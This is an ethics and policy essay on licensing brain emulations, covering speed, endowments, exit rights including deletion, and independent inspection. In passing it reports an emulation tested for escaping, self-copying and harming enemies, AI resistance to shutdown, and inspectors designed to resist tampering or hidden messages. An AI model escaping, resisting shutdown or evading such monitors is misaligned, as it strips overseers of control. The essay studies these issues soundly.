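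### The effect of speed

Bostrom and Shulman calculate how long an experience lasts for a digital mind by multiplying clock time by running speed. A minimum welfare standard that ignored speed could be badly wrong. Suppose an emulation spends 23 hours contentedly at normal speed, then one hour of clock time in distress at 1,000 times normal speed. It is content for 96% of the day by the clock, but in distress for 98% of its subjective time (1,000 of 1,023 hours).

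Isolation shows the same effect. The Mandela Rules define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and prohibit it for more than 15 consecutive days. The foreword to Shalev's *Mapping Solitary Confinement* (2024) describes a high risk of torture and ill-treatment in this kind of isolation. If an emulation runs at *s* times normal speed, the clock time it takes to reach the limit is

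15 days ÷ *s*.

An emulation left alone at 1,000 times normal speed would pass the fifteen-day limit after 21.6 minutes of clock time. At 100 times normal speed it would take 3.6 hours, and at a tenth of normal speed 150 days.

Human visitors could not keep the fastest of these emulations company, because a one-minute greeting would last almost 17 subjective hours. Such an emulation would need companions that ran at a similar speed, or the holder would have to slow it down for visits.

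A licence should also set a stricter limit on solitary confinement than the fifteen days in the Mandela Rules. The Rules permit shorter periods only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and subject to independent review, and they are written for people detained by a state. An emulation has not been convicted of anything, so a licence should forbid enforced isolation except in an emergency. Emulations that enjoy solitude should be free to have it, as long as company is available when they want it.

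Speed also affects how quickly help must arrive. If a fault caused pain and an engineer took an hour to respond, an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience nearly six weeks of suffering. Automatic alarms could pause it much sooner, but only for faults that somebody had anticipated. A speed limit would be a simpler protection, and a regulator could raise it for holders that proved they could provide company and emergency help at higher speeds. Running very slowly is also a problem, because if an emulation ran at a tenth of normal speed, its friends would age ten years for every year it experienced. The emulation should choose its own speed within the permitted range.

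### Paying for the floor

A holder might provide good conditions for years and then run out of money. One remedy is an endowment, a fund whose investment income covers the running costs. The idea comes from charities and family trusts, not from a published proposal about emulation. Suppose that running one emulation at normal speed costs $100,000 a year, an invented figure, and that the fund earns 2% a year after inflation. To pay the cost indefinitely without using up the capital, the fund would need

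$100,000 ÷ 0.02 = $5 million.

If the annual cost rises in proportion to running speed and the number of copies, so does the endowment:

| Speed | Copies | Annual cost | Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of normal | 1 | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Normal | 1 | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Normal | 10 | $1 million | $50 million |
| 10 times normal | 10 | $10 million | $500 million |
| 1,000 times normal | 1 | $100 million | $5 billion |

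The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a return of 1%, a single emulation at normal speed would need $10 million. If computing costs fell by 10% every year, it would need only about $830,000 ($100,000 ÷ 0.12). Linssen and Koene accept that the cost of computing may approach zero in the distant future. But if a regulator relied on a 10% annual fall and costs stayed level, the $830,000 fund would run out in about nine years.

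An emulation can survive a shortage of money by running more slowly. If the fund's income halved, the emulation could run at half speed and lose no subjective time, though it would find it harder to keep up with people outside. A licence could require the holder to slow the emulation during a shortage, and then to store it if necessary, before anyone considered deletion.

If one emulation were copied to make ten and they shared the original $5 million endowment, each could afford to run at only a tenth of normal speed. The licence should therefore require a new endowment before each copy starts. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that a society with a universal safety net for digital minds would soon have to limit their reproduction.

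An endowment is easy for a regulator to verify, especially if an independent trustee holds the money, but most dying donors do not have $5 million. A company might offer to pay in return for the emulation's labour, which would give the company a reason to make it hard for the emulation to leave. Some donors might choose a cheaper emulation, and Linssen and Koene fear that people who could not afford a good one would have to live with mental or physical impairments. They suggest that emulations could be given legal rights to minimum fidelity, backups and protection against viruses. A shared insurance fund might reduce the cost, since it would pay only when a holder failed, but it could run short of money if several large holders failed together.

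### Severity limits and humane endpoints

Animal research already has rules for limiting suffering in beings that cannot leave. European law requires researchers to classify most procedures in advance as mild, moderate or severe, and generally forbids severe suffering that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. Researchers also set humane endpoints, such as a certain loss of body weight, at which they must end an animal's part in an experiment early. *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (Sandberg, 2015) suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for an emulated one.

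The endpoints used in animal research would be worth copying in an emulation licence because researchers choose them beforehand, when they are not under deadline pressure to decide that the subject is coping. For an emulation, they might include pain that has not eased after ten subjective minutes, or neural activity that resembles a seizure. A laboratory often kills an animal that reaches its endpoint, but a licence holder could pause an emulation while engineers looked for the fault. The emulation's right of exit would govern whether to end its existence.

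The severity categories are a worse model. They allow researchers to hurt animals to benefit others if the expected benefit is large enough, whereas research on people normally requires their consent however useful it is. The categories are also harder to apply to emulations, because a technician can see that a mouse has lost weight, but the holder of an emulation controls the virtual body, the brain readings and the alarm.

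### Meeting the standard without helping the emulation

Bradley and Saad observe that the company in their story has a reason to prevent Emma from appearing to suffer, which is different from a reason to prevent her suffering. A licence could make this worse by penalising companies when their emulations appear to suffer.

The most troubling way for a holder to comply with a limit on suffering would be to edit the emulation. Suppose a holder keeps an emulation alone in an empty virtual room and raises its mood until it no longer minds. It will say it is happy, act happy and probably have the brain readings of a happy person. It may really be happy. The limit would therefore not protect it, but a list of required conditions that included company would. This is the strongest reason to include a list.

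Editing out pain is less obviously wrong. Live Science quotes Sandberg's suggestion that emulations of animals might have no pain systems. Bradley and Saad think disabling Emma's pain system would probably harm her by impairing how she functions. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly. A virtual body need not suffer lasting injuries, but the brain areas that handle pain are also involved in fear and learning, so removing them might change far more than the engineers intended.

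A complete ban on editing would be cruel, however, since a depressed emulation might want treatment. Linssen and Koene note that people disagree even about direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre, which some consider unethical and others regard as part of a right to control one's own mind. The licence could allow the emulation to ask for an edit but forbid the licence holder from imposing one or making it a condition of better treatment.

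Bostrom and Shulman suggest a further check, in which an earlier saved version of a mind reviews later changes. Staff would save the emulation, make the edit, let the edited version live with it for a while, then wake the saved version and ask it to approve or veto the result. Because the edit would not have affected its judgement, the saved version could object to a contentment that the edited version would defend. But somebody would have to decide what the saved version saw, and a holder could show it only the good days. The procedure would also leave two running minds, each with an interest in continuing. It might be justified for a major edit but not for every adjustment of a virtual painkiller.

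A holder could also comply by pausing the emulation. If staff paused it at the first sign of distress and ran it for ten pleasant minutes a year, it would spend all its subjective time above the zero point while its friends grew old and died. To prevent this, the licence should count clock time as well as subjective time and require the holder to restart a paused emulation after a short repair period, unless the emulation had asked to stay paused.

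If the minimum standard were a percentage of pleasant time, a licensee could meet it by adding pleasant hours instead of preventing suffering. One hour of misery followed by 99 pleasant hours would satisfy a 99% rule, and at 1,000 times normal speed the pleasant hours would take only about six minutes. Bradley and Saad doubt that most licensees would provide even this much compensation, since many shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had a good life. An absolute limit on severe distress would be harder to evade, because later pleasure could not make up for a breach.

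Finally, a holder could look after only the aspects of welfare it had to report. If the licence required a monthly mood questionnaire, the holder might give the emulation an easy week beforehand and neglect anything the questions left out. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing the dates and measures themselves and giving no notice. A holder should face a fine for hiding an emulation's distress or failing to treat it, but not merely because the distress occurred, since some is unavoidable.

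## Exit: pausing, leaving work, moving and ending

An emulation that is unhappy despite the welfare floor needs a way out. People who dislike their situation can sleep, resign, move house or, in some countries, get a doctor's help to die. The equivalents for an emulation are pausing, refusing work or research, moving to another holder and choosing permanent deletion. The 2026 essay on graded licences lists exit rights among its possible conditions, but these four categories are an extrapolation from the rules on employment, research and medicine.

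| Exit | What the emulation must be able to do | What others must do | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Trigger the pause itself | Keep the file safe and restart it on time | Yes, except for the clock time lost |
| Refuse work or research | Say no and remember having said it | Keep running it in the same conditions | Yes |
| Move | Choose a new holder | Accept it, transfer it and erase the old copies | Only if the old holder takes it back |
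| Delete | Ask repeatedly, with capacity | Find and erase every copy and backup | No |

### Why each exit needs other people

A licence could require a pause switch in the emulation's virtual surroundings, and inspectors could test it on every visit. A paused emulation could not restart itself or notice that nobody had restarted it, so before pausing, it should name a restart date and someone to enforce it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, propose a similar arrangement for AI systems that have legal rights. Each system would appoint an agent to argue for it during any suspension, and the government would keep a register of agents. They are mainly concerned with suspending dangerous systems, but an emulation that paused voluntarily would need an agent just as much.

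Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep and think it may do even less harm, because a suspended system does not age or lose future opportunities. That is too optimistic for a copy of a human being, which might wake from a ten-year pause to find that its mother had died and its husband had remarried.

A holder can get round an emulation's refusal to work by loading a version saved before the refusal. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's makers routinely return her to earlier, more productive states, because she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. If they keep resetting her to that point, she will never get tired enough of the job to resign. The right to refuse work therefore depends on continuous memory, and a licence should forbid holders to restore an earlier version without the emulation's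 consent, except after a hardware failure.

To move an emulation, staff would pause it, send the file to the new holder, check it, start it there and erase the original. Bostrom and Shulman think that a transfer between computers can count as survival, and need not be objectionable if the mind agrees to it. An emulation that disagreed could ask for its hardware to be moved too. Confirming the erasure is harder, because nobody can prove that the old holder has not kept a copy. If it has, a second emulation that remembers asking to leave is still there. Heavy penalties for keeping copies and rewards for whistleblowers would help, but this part of the condition fails the test of independent verification.

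### Work or an endless pause

A company could tell an emulation that it may stop work whenever it likes, but that the company will then pause it until it has other work for it. Alexander and Simon hold that an ordinary suspension restricts a mind's liberty without infringing its right to continue existing, but they accept that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. By that reasoning, the emulation must choose between working and dying, even though nobody has threatened to delete it. Bostrom and Shulman say that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, and agreeing to work in order to avoid dying would not be real consent.

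A long pause is hard to tell from an endless one, because the company can always claim that it means to restart the emulation next year. Alexander and Simon suggest reviewing suspensions at regular intervals and making the government justify continuing them. A licence could require the same justification from its holder. Any involuntary pause longer than the short repair period that the welfare floor allows would need the regulator's approval, which would expire on a fixed date.

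The emulation also needs to be able to live decently after it stops work. Its endowment would have to cover its running costs without its wages, and the welfare floor would have to be the same whether it worked or not. Otherwise the holder could make idleness so dull that work was the only tolerable choice. Companies would create fewer emulations on these terms, since each might resign on its first day. That reduction is acceptable because emulations need these protections to be able to refuse work in practice.

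### A right to move with nowhere to go

Other holders may not want to take an emulation that wishes to leave, because it has a costly defect, has a record of complaints, does not intend to work, or has software that runs only on its current holder's system. In a market with two licensed holders, each might also refuse the other's emulations to discourage its own from leaving. An emulation that no other holder would take could not use its right to move.

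Energy regulation offers a partial remedy. When a British gas or electricity supplier fails, the regulator can appoint another company to take on its customers. An emulation authority could appoint a holder of last resort, paid for by a levy on all holders, and require a common file format. The emulation's endowment should transfer with it, so that the new holder does not have to fund it indefinitely. Even then, a holder of last resort might provide little more than the legal minimum, and an emulation with friends and interesting work might put up with bad treatment to keep them.

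A right to move can harm an emulation if the emulation's holder uses that right to get rid of it. A company that wanted to escape inspection could persuade its emulations to request a transfer to a country with weaker rules. The agent, or someone else outside the company, should therefore explain the destination to the emulation before it agrees.

### Deletion in the first frightened hour

An emulation might wake, panic and beg staff to delete it. They should pause it at once, as they would for any confused emulation that asked. A pause stops the distress and, unlike deletion, leaves every other option open. Engineers could look for a fault, then wake the emulation in calmer surroundings with somebody it knew. Because this would mean waking it against its stated wishes, staff should not keep repeating the attempt. If it still wanted to end and had the capacity to decide, a formal procedure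 could begin.

Assisted dying laws offer a model for that procedure. Oregon's law, in force since 1997, originally required a written request and two spoken requests at least 15 days apart. A second doctor also had to confirm the diagnosis and the patient's capacity. Under a 2021 Canadian law, people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable must wait at least 90 days after their first assessment begins. Canada's 90-day wait is the better starting point because an emulation may have centuries ahead of it.

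Each safeguard would need adapting. Repeated requests show a settled wish only if they come from one continuous run, since a holder could otherwise restart an emulation until it happened to ask twice. The second assessor should be an engineer rather than another clinician. A psychiatrist can judge whether the emulation understands its decision, but someone also has to check the logs for a fault or edit that might have caused the wish.

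The waiting period gives the person time to reconsider, which depends on subjective time, and gives other people time to investigate, which depends on clock time. The two are the same for a human patient but differ for an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed. If the law required 90 days by the clock, the emulation would experience a wait of almost 250 years. If it required 90 subjective days, the assessors would have just over two hours to investigate.

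The solution is to require both periods and use a pause to fit them together. If an emulation runs at *s* times normal speed, needs *T* subjective days to reflect and must give the assessors *C* days by the clock, it can spend

*C* − *T* ÷ *s*

days paused. With both periods set at 90 days and a speed of 100, the emulation would run for a total of 21.6 hours and stay paused for the other 89.1 days. The running time should include several interviews at a speed humans can follow, which would lengthen it slightly. At a tenth of normal speed the formula gives a negative number, because reflection alone takes 900 days. The assessors would finish long before the emulation did, and the holder should speed it up if the hardware allows.

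In Oregon, patients who choose assisted dying take the lethal drug themselves, and about a third of those who receive a prescription are not known to have used it. An emulation should likewise trigger its own final pause. The regulator could then keep the paused file for another month before erasing it, in case an investigator discovered that somebody had threatened the emulation. Such a delay after the last step is impossible under any assisted dying law. The regulator should keep the file, rather than the emulation's holder, because an emulation that distrusted its holder might fear being restarted.

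Some emulations will ask for deletion because they have a fault that nobody can yet repair. *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, a paper about ending a terminal patient's life to preserve the body for possible revival, argues that this differs ethically from euthanasia and that objections to euthanasia should not apply to it. The distinction is sharper for an emulation, because engineers can restart a paused program, while nobody has revived a frozen person. A request to stay paused until a cure exists should therefore need only light checks. The emulation would still depend on somebody looking for the cure. Alexander and Simon suggest that governments might have to spend a certain amount each year on research for the systems they have quarantined, and a licence could require similar spending from its holder.

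BioEdge quotes Sandberg as saying that if people may not pull the plug on a biological human, they may not do it to the equivalent emulation either. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent any emulation from choosing deletion in a country that forbids assisted dying. That would be harsher for emulations than for humans, because humans eventually die regardless of the law, while an emulation could remain in a life it hated for as long as somebody paid to run it.

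### When a backup will wake up

A holder might grant an emulation's deletion request and then start last month's backup. BioEdge asks whether an emulated being is really dead if identical copies exist, and whether repeatedly deleting copies would respect its dignity. Starting the backup is wrong whether or not it is the same person. If it is, the holder has revived someone who asked to die, without their memories of the past month. If it isn't, the holder has put a new person in the circumstances that made the previous one want to die.

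Deletion should cover every saved version, including the original scan, unless the emulation asks to keep one. Some would ask, because they might want to be restored from it. For example, an emulation that had been depressed for a month after a badly judged edit might want staff to restore the version from the day before the edit. Losing a month of memories is closer to drastic medical treatment than to death, and the emulation should be able to choose restoration before it decides on deletion.

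### One of two identical copies

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks how much an additional copy of a life is worth. In his thought experiment, Alice is 21 and terminally ill, and there is just enough time to scan her brain. Programmers can run her emulated life *N* times, or run the lives of *N* different people once each. Every life is equally good, and the emulations are sealed from the outside world. Each run of Alice has the same inputs, so all her runs are identical.

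If each life has a value *V* and values add up, creating *N* copies of one person, Alice, and creating *N* different people are both worth *N* × *V*, and copying Alice is probably cheaper. Kent describes two intuitions against this. "Replication futility" is the view that running Alice again adds nothing, so all her runs together are worth *V*. "Replication inferiority" is the weaker view that the copies are worth less than the same number of different people. He finds it hard to escape the feeling that a billion identical Alices would be a poorer creation than a billion individuals. He also points out that copies are hard to count, since someone could divide every wire in a computer lengthwise and describe the result as several computers running the same program.

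Bostrom and Shulman take the opposite view, that two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If two identical copies are in pain, then on their view deleting one halves the suffering. On the futility view, deleting one may achieve nothing, because the same suffering continues in the other.

But perfectly identical copies could not disagree about whether to end, because they have the same states and inputs. If one asks for deletion, the other asks at the same moment. If only one wants to end, they have already diverged. Kent extends his intuitions to copies that are almost identical, but his examples are differences much smaller than a wish to die, such as a pixel that is briefly the wrong shade. He also assumes that nobody outside ever meets the copies, whereas a real emulation may have a job and a daughter.

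The surviving copy reduces the loss, because the daughter still has a version of her mother and most of the memories remain. That is for the emulation to weigh, and it does not justify a shorter waiting period. The surviving copy should have no veto, although its contentment is useful evidence. If two recent copies of one person differ this much, the cause is more likely to be a fault or bad treatment than a considered judgement about life, so the assessors should compare the copies' circumstances before approving anything.

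Replication futility implies that deleting 999 of a company's thousand near-identical clerks would lose almost nothing of value, so the company would have an obvious use for the idea. Kent warns against applying such reasoning to existing humans, because arguments about how similar people are could easily become coded attempts to dehumanise a group. He has no agreed measure of how different two lives are, so a regulator could not set a threshold of similarity above which a copy lost its protection. Each running copy should have its own right to decide whether it ends.

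### Emma and the case for delay

Letting an emulation leave may sometimes be dangerous. Bradley and Saad tell the story of Emma, an emulation in 2080, decades after a series of disasters led governments to ban more advanced conventional AI. A company called OpenMind turns to brain emulation instead, and safety rules require it to test Emma in a secure laboratory. Its engineers trick her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, then watch whether she takes apparent opportunities to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. After each bad choice, they erase her memory and adjust her. They also attach fear and anxiety to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them, and give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. When they tell her what she is, she says she would prefer to leave, but security systems defeat all her attempts. This stage takes just under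 two years of clock time, or about ten million subjective years, after which customers can hire her.

Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind creates Emma purely for use, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, and deceives, brainwashes, spies on, exploits and confines her. It also stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Most of these wrongs are hard to avoid if the aim is to make her safe. For example, a test of how she would behave after escaping works only if she believes she has escaped, and keeping the laboratory secure means stopping her from leaving. A developer would also have to rule out wrongs that nobody has yet identified.

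They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating minds like Emma's, and that society should delay until it has resolved the ethical problems. They do not claim that making such a mind safe by ethical means is impossible, or that Emma's story is a forecast. Doubt about whether she is conscious does not remove the presumption. They argue that even a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human's would call for a justification, because so many copies of her live through so many lifetimes.

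OpenMind might plead self-defence. Bradley and Saad reply that deleting Emma for what she might do is like assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could cause a catastrophe, and that OpenMind created the danger. The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. They answer that if every company reasons that way, the companies together produce the race each fears.

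### Restrictions with compensation

Bostrom and Shulman think that society could justify restricting a dangerous mind if it made amends. They suggest that AI systems may be owed compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety, especially once the dangerous period is over. Developers could save a system's state so that it could receive the benefits later. For an emulation, this might mean years of confinement or storage followed by freedom and a generous income.

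Alexander and Simon rely on the law of quarantine and involuntary commitment, which lets a state detain people who have done nothing wrong if they endanger others. The state must use the least restrictive means that will work, and the person can challenge the decision. In their view, a reversible suspension would usually meet that standard, while deletion might not. They add that a credible promise of revival would make a system less likely to resist being switched off, because it would have much less to lose. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety (2026)* questions whether safety and welfare conflict, arguing that any states resembling welfare in an AI system would affect its behaviour, so developers have a safety reason to attend to them. It discusses AI models in general, but a resentful emulation could also be more dangerous than a contented one.

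These replies are good reasons to restrict a dangerous emulation that already exists, but they do little to justify creating one. A quarantined patient caught the disease by bad luck, while Emma is dangerous because OpenMind made her. Alexander and Simon accept this distinction, since they say that a ban on building such systems may be plan A and offer their own scheme as plan B. Bradley and Saad point out that even a paid worker may be exploited if she cannot look for another job or access her wages, and that an innocent prisoner is wronged however pleasant the prison is.

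How much of this applies to a licensed emulation depends on what its holder wants it for. A copy of one consenting adult starts with an adult's values, so there is less reason to retrain it than there was with Emma. A regulator could reduce most of the danger without altering the mind, by limiting its speed, copies and network access. The argument for delay is therefore much weaker for a retired teacher emulated at normal speed than for workers mass-produced for sale to armies.

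Exits also differ in how much they affect safety. A paused emulation is harmless, and so is one that refuses ordinary work such as bookkeeping, so emulations should always have the right to do either. An emulation that refuses a safety test or moves to a holder with poor security might put other people at risk, and a regulator could reasonably delay either step while it investigated. Deletion removes any danger, so a regulator worried about safety might approve requests for it too quickly.

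### Deletion as a way to remove complainants

Holders would have their own reasons to welcome deletion requests. Repairing a fault or improving an emulation's surroundings costs money, while deletion ends the expense and destroys the main witness to any neglect. Without breaking any rule about consent, a holder could neglect an emulation that complained, refuse its requests to move, and wait for it to request deletion as the only exit left open.

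Deletions would also make a holder's record look better. Suppose ten of a holder's 100 emulations are miserable, and eight of those ten obtain deletion. The proportion who are miserable falls from 10% to about 2% (two out of 92), although nobody's treatment has improved. A regulator that relied on surveys of living emulations would conclude that the holder had done well, so it should count deletions alongside survey results and compare deletion rates between holders.

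Every deletion request should therefore start an investigation of the holder as well as an assessment of the emulation. Before approving deletion, the regulator should offer the emulation a transfer to the holder of last resort and a trial period there. The emulation could decline this offer. The regulator should also take its own copy of the complaint records, so that the evidence remains available after the emulation is deleted.

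The financial rules matter as much as the investigation. In the earlier illustration, a holder set aside $5 million to run one emulation at normal speed. If the holder got that money back, it would gain $5 million whenever an emulation chose to be deleted. The money should instead go to the shared insurance fund or the holder of last resort. The holder should also be barred from replacing the emulation with another copy of the same donor. Otherwise, it could use deletion to replace an emulation that had learned to complain with a copy that hadn't.

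## Independent oversight of an emulation's treatment

A holder can hide almost anything from people who have to take its word if it deletes emulations that complain or restores them to a version from before the complaint. The welfare floor and the exits therefore depend on oversight from outside the company. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* calls for oversight mechanisms to be in place before anyone needs them.

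### Three jobs for different people

People use "oversight" for three jobs. A licensing authority grants licences and punishes holders that break the conditions. An inspector looks inside the system to find out how the holder treats its emulations. An advocate speaks for one emulation. This division comes from prison inspection and organ donation, not from a published scheme for emulations.

A single body would do a bad job of approving holders, inspecting how they treat emulations, and advocating for the emulations. An authority that has approved a holder has a reason not to look too hard for cruelty, because finding it would embarrass the authority. An inspector needs both the holder and the emulation to trust the findings, but an advocate should take the emulation's side even when the evidence is mixed, as a defence lawyer does.

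| | Licensing authority | Inspector | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | Government or parliament, by published criteria | A separate public body, for a fixed term | The emulation, or the donor until the emulation can choose |
| Who pays | Mainly taxpayers, so that closing a holder costs the authority nothing | Its own public budget | A fund outside the holder's control |
| What it needs access to | Accounts, contracts and staff | Machines, logs and, within limits, the emulation's brain activity | Private conversation with the emulation |

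Most of the inspector's column follows the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *Guidelines on national preventive mechanisms* (2010), which cover the national teams that visit prisons and other places of detention. Under the guidelines, governments should choose the members openly and set their terms of office, and any grounds for dismissing them, in law. The team should control its own money, decide how often to visit, arrive unannounced and talk to detainees in private. If the body that houses the team has other duties, the team should have its own staff and budget, which is a good reason to keep the inspector out of the licensing department.

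Two of the rules need adapting. In a prison, a private interview requires a room with a closed door, but a holder can listen to anything that happens on its own computers. The inspector would have to move the emulation to another machine, interview it there and return it with its memory of the interview intact. The guidelines also forbid reprisals against anyone who talks to the team, even if what they said was inaccurate. A holder could retaliate without any visible sign by restoring a version saved before the interview, which would erase the emulation's memory of it. As a simple check, the advocate could begin each meeting by asking what the emulation remembers of the last one.

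### Research ethics boards

In the United States, committees called institutional review boards examine the ethics and safety of research on people. Basl argues in *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness* that conscious beings made in a laboratory would also be research subjects, but that no oversight exists to protect them. He imagines scientists who inject human stem cells into the brains of guppies, hoping to make the brains more like ours for research on Parkinson's disease. The scientists plan to care for the fish as ordinary guppies, but if the experiment works, the fish will deserve much better care than ordinary guppies receive.

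Basl would presume against creating artificial consciousness and assess each research programme individually. A programme could overcome the presumption if it was very unlikely to create a being with interests, or if the researchers took enough care to learn what was good for their subjects. He also allows that some research may be valuable enough to justify going ahead however badly life goes for the beings it creates, as happens in animal research. A board for emulations should not be able to approve research on that last ground. It could then let a laboratory keep a copy of a human being in misery to develop a dementia drug, which no board could approve for a living volunteer.

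Butlin and Lappas's *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* puts more weight on policies that research organisations adopt for themselves. Such policies may improve how well-meaning laboratories behave, but outsiders could not verify that a laboratory was following them.

It is hard to establish whether ethics boards protect anyone. Chomanski cites one severe critic of the boards and several reviews that found no workable criteria for judging them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, reached a similar conclusion in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). It reported that two agencies oversee about 2,300 boards. One aimed to carry out three or four routine inspections a year, and the other, the Food and Drug Administration, averaged 133. These inspections check whether boards follow the regulations, but neither agency had assessed whether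 the boards' reviews protect people, partly because no validated measure exists.

Progress since then has been slow. The FDA calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times its current number. At its current pace, inspecting them all would take about 15 years. In October 2024, officials held a public meeting where experts discussed four ways to measure boards' effectiveness. *OHRP and FDA Webinar Summary and Resources* (Salim, 2025) lists them as checks on studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of boards' discussions. One speaker warned that participants may have a bad experience because of how staff ran a study, regardless of what the board had approved. Another said that different boards reach different decisions on the same proposal. The speakers still wanted agreement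 on what "effectiveness" meant. GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented, although the government had introduced no new measure. In a policy brief, the foundation Arnold Ventures asks Congress to order the development of specific metrics.

None of this proves that the boards fail, and they may prevent many bad studies that nobody hears about. But an emulation regulator that copied them would be adopting a system whose effects are unknown. Boards also spend most of their effort reviewing plans before research begins, so they would suit the decision to start an emulation better than oversight in the years that follow.

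An American review board counts as "independent" if it is not part of an institution that conducts or sponsors research. This does not guarantee freedom from commercial pressure, since a commercial board that turns down too many studies may lose customers. Independent boards reviewed 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, while private equity investment helped to merge them into fewer, larger firms. The FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had picked for inspection. It now plans to visit them at least every five years.

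Weak oversight can do more damage than none, because people rely on it. A donor might refuse to sign with an unregulated company but trust a licensed one, and a journalist might drop a story about mistreatment after seeing a clean inspection report. If the inspections miss mistreatment, this trust leaves the donor's emulation worse off. With the holder's cooperation, a regulator could test its inspectors by secretly planting harmless breaches, such as a fake record of an unauthorised edit, and publishing how many the inspectors found.

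### What child protection shows

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse, since somebody could imprison, mistreat or murder a digital mind invisibly inside a computer. Chomanski is pessimistic about this model. He cites studies that found no benefit from child-protection work and anecdotes about officials who abused their position. He adds that those who hold digital minds will probably lack the affection that restrains most parents.

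His main citation supports a narrower claim. *Is child protective services effective?* (Russell, Kerwin and Halverson, 2018) compares families at similar risk, using a year of case records from 2010–11. Families that received services were about as likely as the others to have another confirmed case of maltreatment. This comparison tests the services that follow an investigation, not the investigation itself, and further maltreatment is only one part of a child's wellbeing. Families receiving services may also see more officials, who may notice abuse that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which could mask a real benefit.

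Newer evidence is more encouraging. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) uses data from a system that scores each report of maltreatment and sends cases above a threshold to investigation by default. Children just above and just below the threshold are very similar, so a sudden difference in their health is probably due to the investigation. Those above it had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months. Independent Women (2025), an American advocacy group that welcomed the study, puts the fall in injury-related insurance claims at 33%. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the investigation itself made the difference, rather than the removal of children or the jailing of parents.

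A randomised trial supports the same conclusion. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, followed 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a computer-generated risk score alongside the usual records, they directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

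Chomanski's pessimism about child protection therefore looks too strong, although two months is a short time and the first study covers only children near the threshold. There is also less evidence than one would expect for such an old institution. Albright, Schwab Reese and Krugman note in *What does effectiveness mean?* that child-protection systems have not historically studied their own effectiveness.

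How much of the benefit would carry over to emulations is less clear. An investigation starts when a teacher, neighbour or doctor reports something, and the evidence that injuries fell came from medical bills, which parents do not write. An emulation may have contact only with the licence holder's staff. The licence would therefore have to provide other sources of reports, for instance by guaranteeing regular calls with friends and requiring automatic alarms to go to the inspector as well as the holder. A regulator could not use risk scores until it had enough past cases to base them on.

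Investigations can also frighten the people they are meant to help. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention the stress and distrust caused by the threat of losing a child. An emulation might keep quiet because a complaint could close the company that employs its friends. A regulator should therefore be able to replace a holder's managers without separating the emulations.

### An inspector who can read minds

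An emulation edited to seem cheerful may fool an interviewer. The surest way to detect the editing is to examine the emulation's stored state and brain activity, but an inspector with that much access could also learn what it thinks of the inspector, whom it loves and how it would vote.

Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector, a software mind that would have full access to the holder's computer, look for crimes, report whether it had found any and then delete its memories of the visit. Its source code might be public so that everyone could check how it worked.

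The idea comes from *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), which concerns treaties between countries that distrust each other. Each country would contribute copies of a trusted emulation to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering, and every member could raise the alarm independently. Its messages would be public and too short to contain a hidden code. The program would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so a country could admit them without fearing that they would carry its secrets home.

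Short messages do limit what can leak. Suppose that the inspector may send only one of four verdicts: no breach, minor breach, serious breach or unable to tell. A choice among four options carries at most

log₂ 4 = 2 bits

of information. Daily inspections for a year could then reveal no more than 730 bits, about as much as 90 typed characters. But a holder facing a large fine would want to see the evidence, and the inspector would have forgotten it. The inspector could leave a sealed copy of the relevant records with a court, to be opened only if the emulation or its advocate agreed. Some private information would then survive the visit.

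The proposal also assumes that people can tell whether the inspector is honest. They could check a short program by reading its public source code, but a mind able to recognise cruelty might depend on billions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar difficulty with software that enforces treaties. If two parties build it together, the more expert one may hide a flaw in it. They suggest that the less expert party could design the software and the other could examine it. Here the regulator would design the inspector and the holder would check it, which works only if the regulator's engineers are good enough to build one.

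The inspector also has to see the real system. A license holder might show the inspector a well-treated emulation while running another on a different machine, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Records of electricity use and of every emulation start-up would help the inspector detect the second machine.

If the inspector is an emulation, its own welfare also matters, because somebody sends it to look at possible torture and then erases its experience. A licence holder that did that to a worker would probably lose its licence. Shulman's inspectors belong to groups whose members willingly accept deletion for a shared cause, but a regulator would have to be very sure that nobody had engineered their willingness. An inspector that was not conscious would be better, if it could do the job.

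An inspector who forgets what they saw has still intruded, just as someone who forgets a diary has still read it. Bostrom and Shulman say that an AI able to model someone's inner thoughts could conceivably violate privacy "merely by thinking". An inspector should therefore begin with evidence that is less private, such as the log of edits and restarts, the virtual surroundings and whether the pause switch works. Reading brain activity should require the emulation's agreement, but a court could authorise it if there were signs that an edit had left the emulation unable to object.

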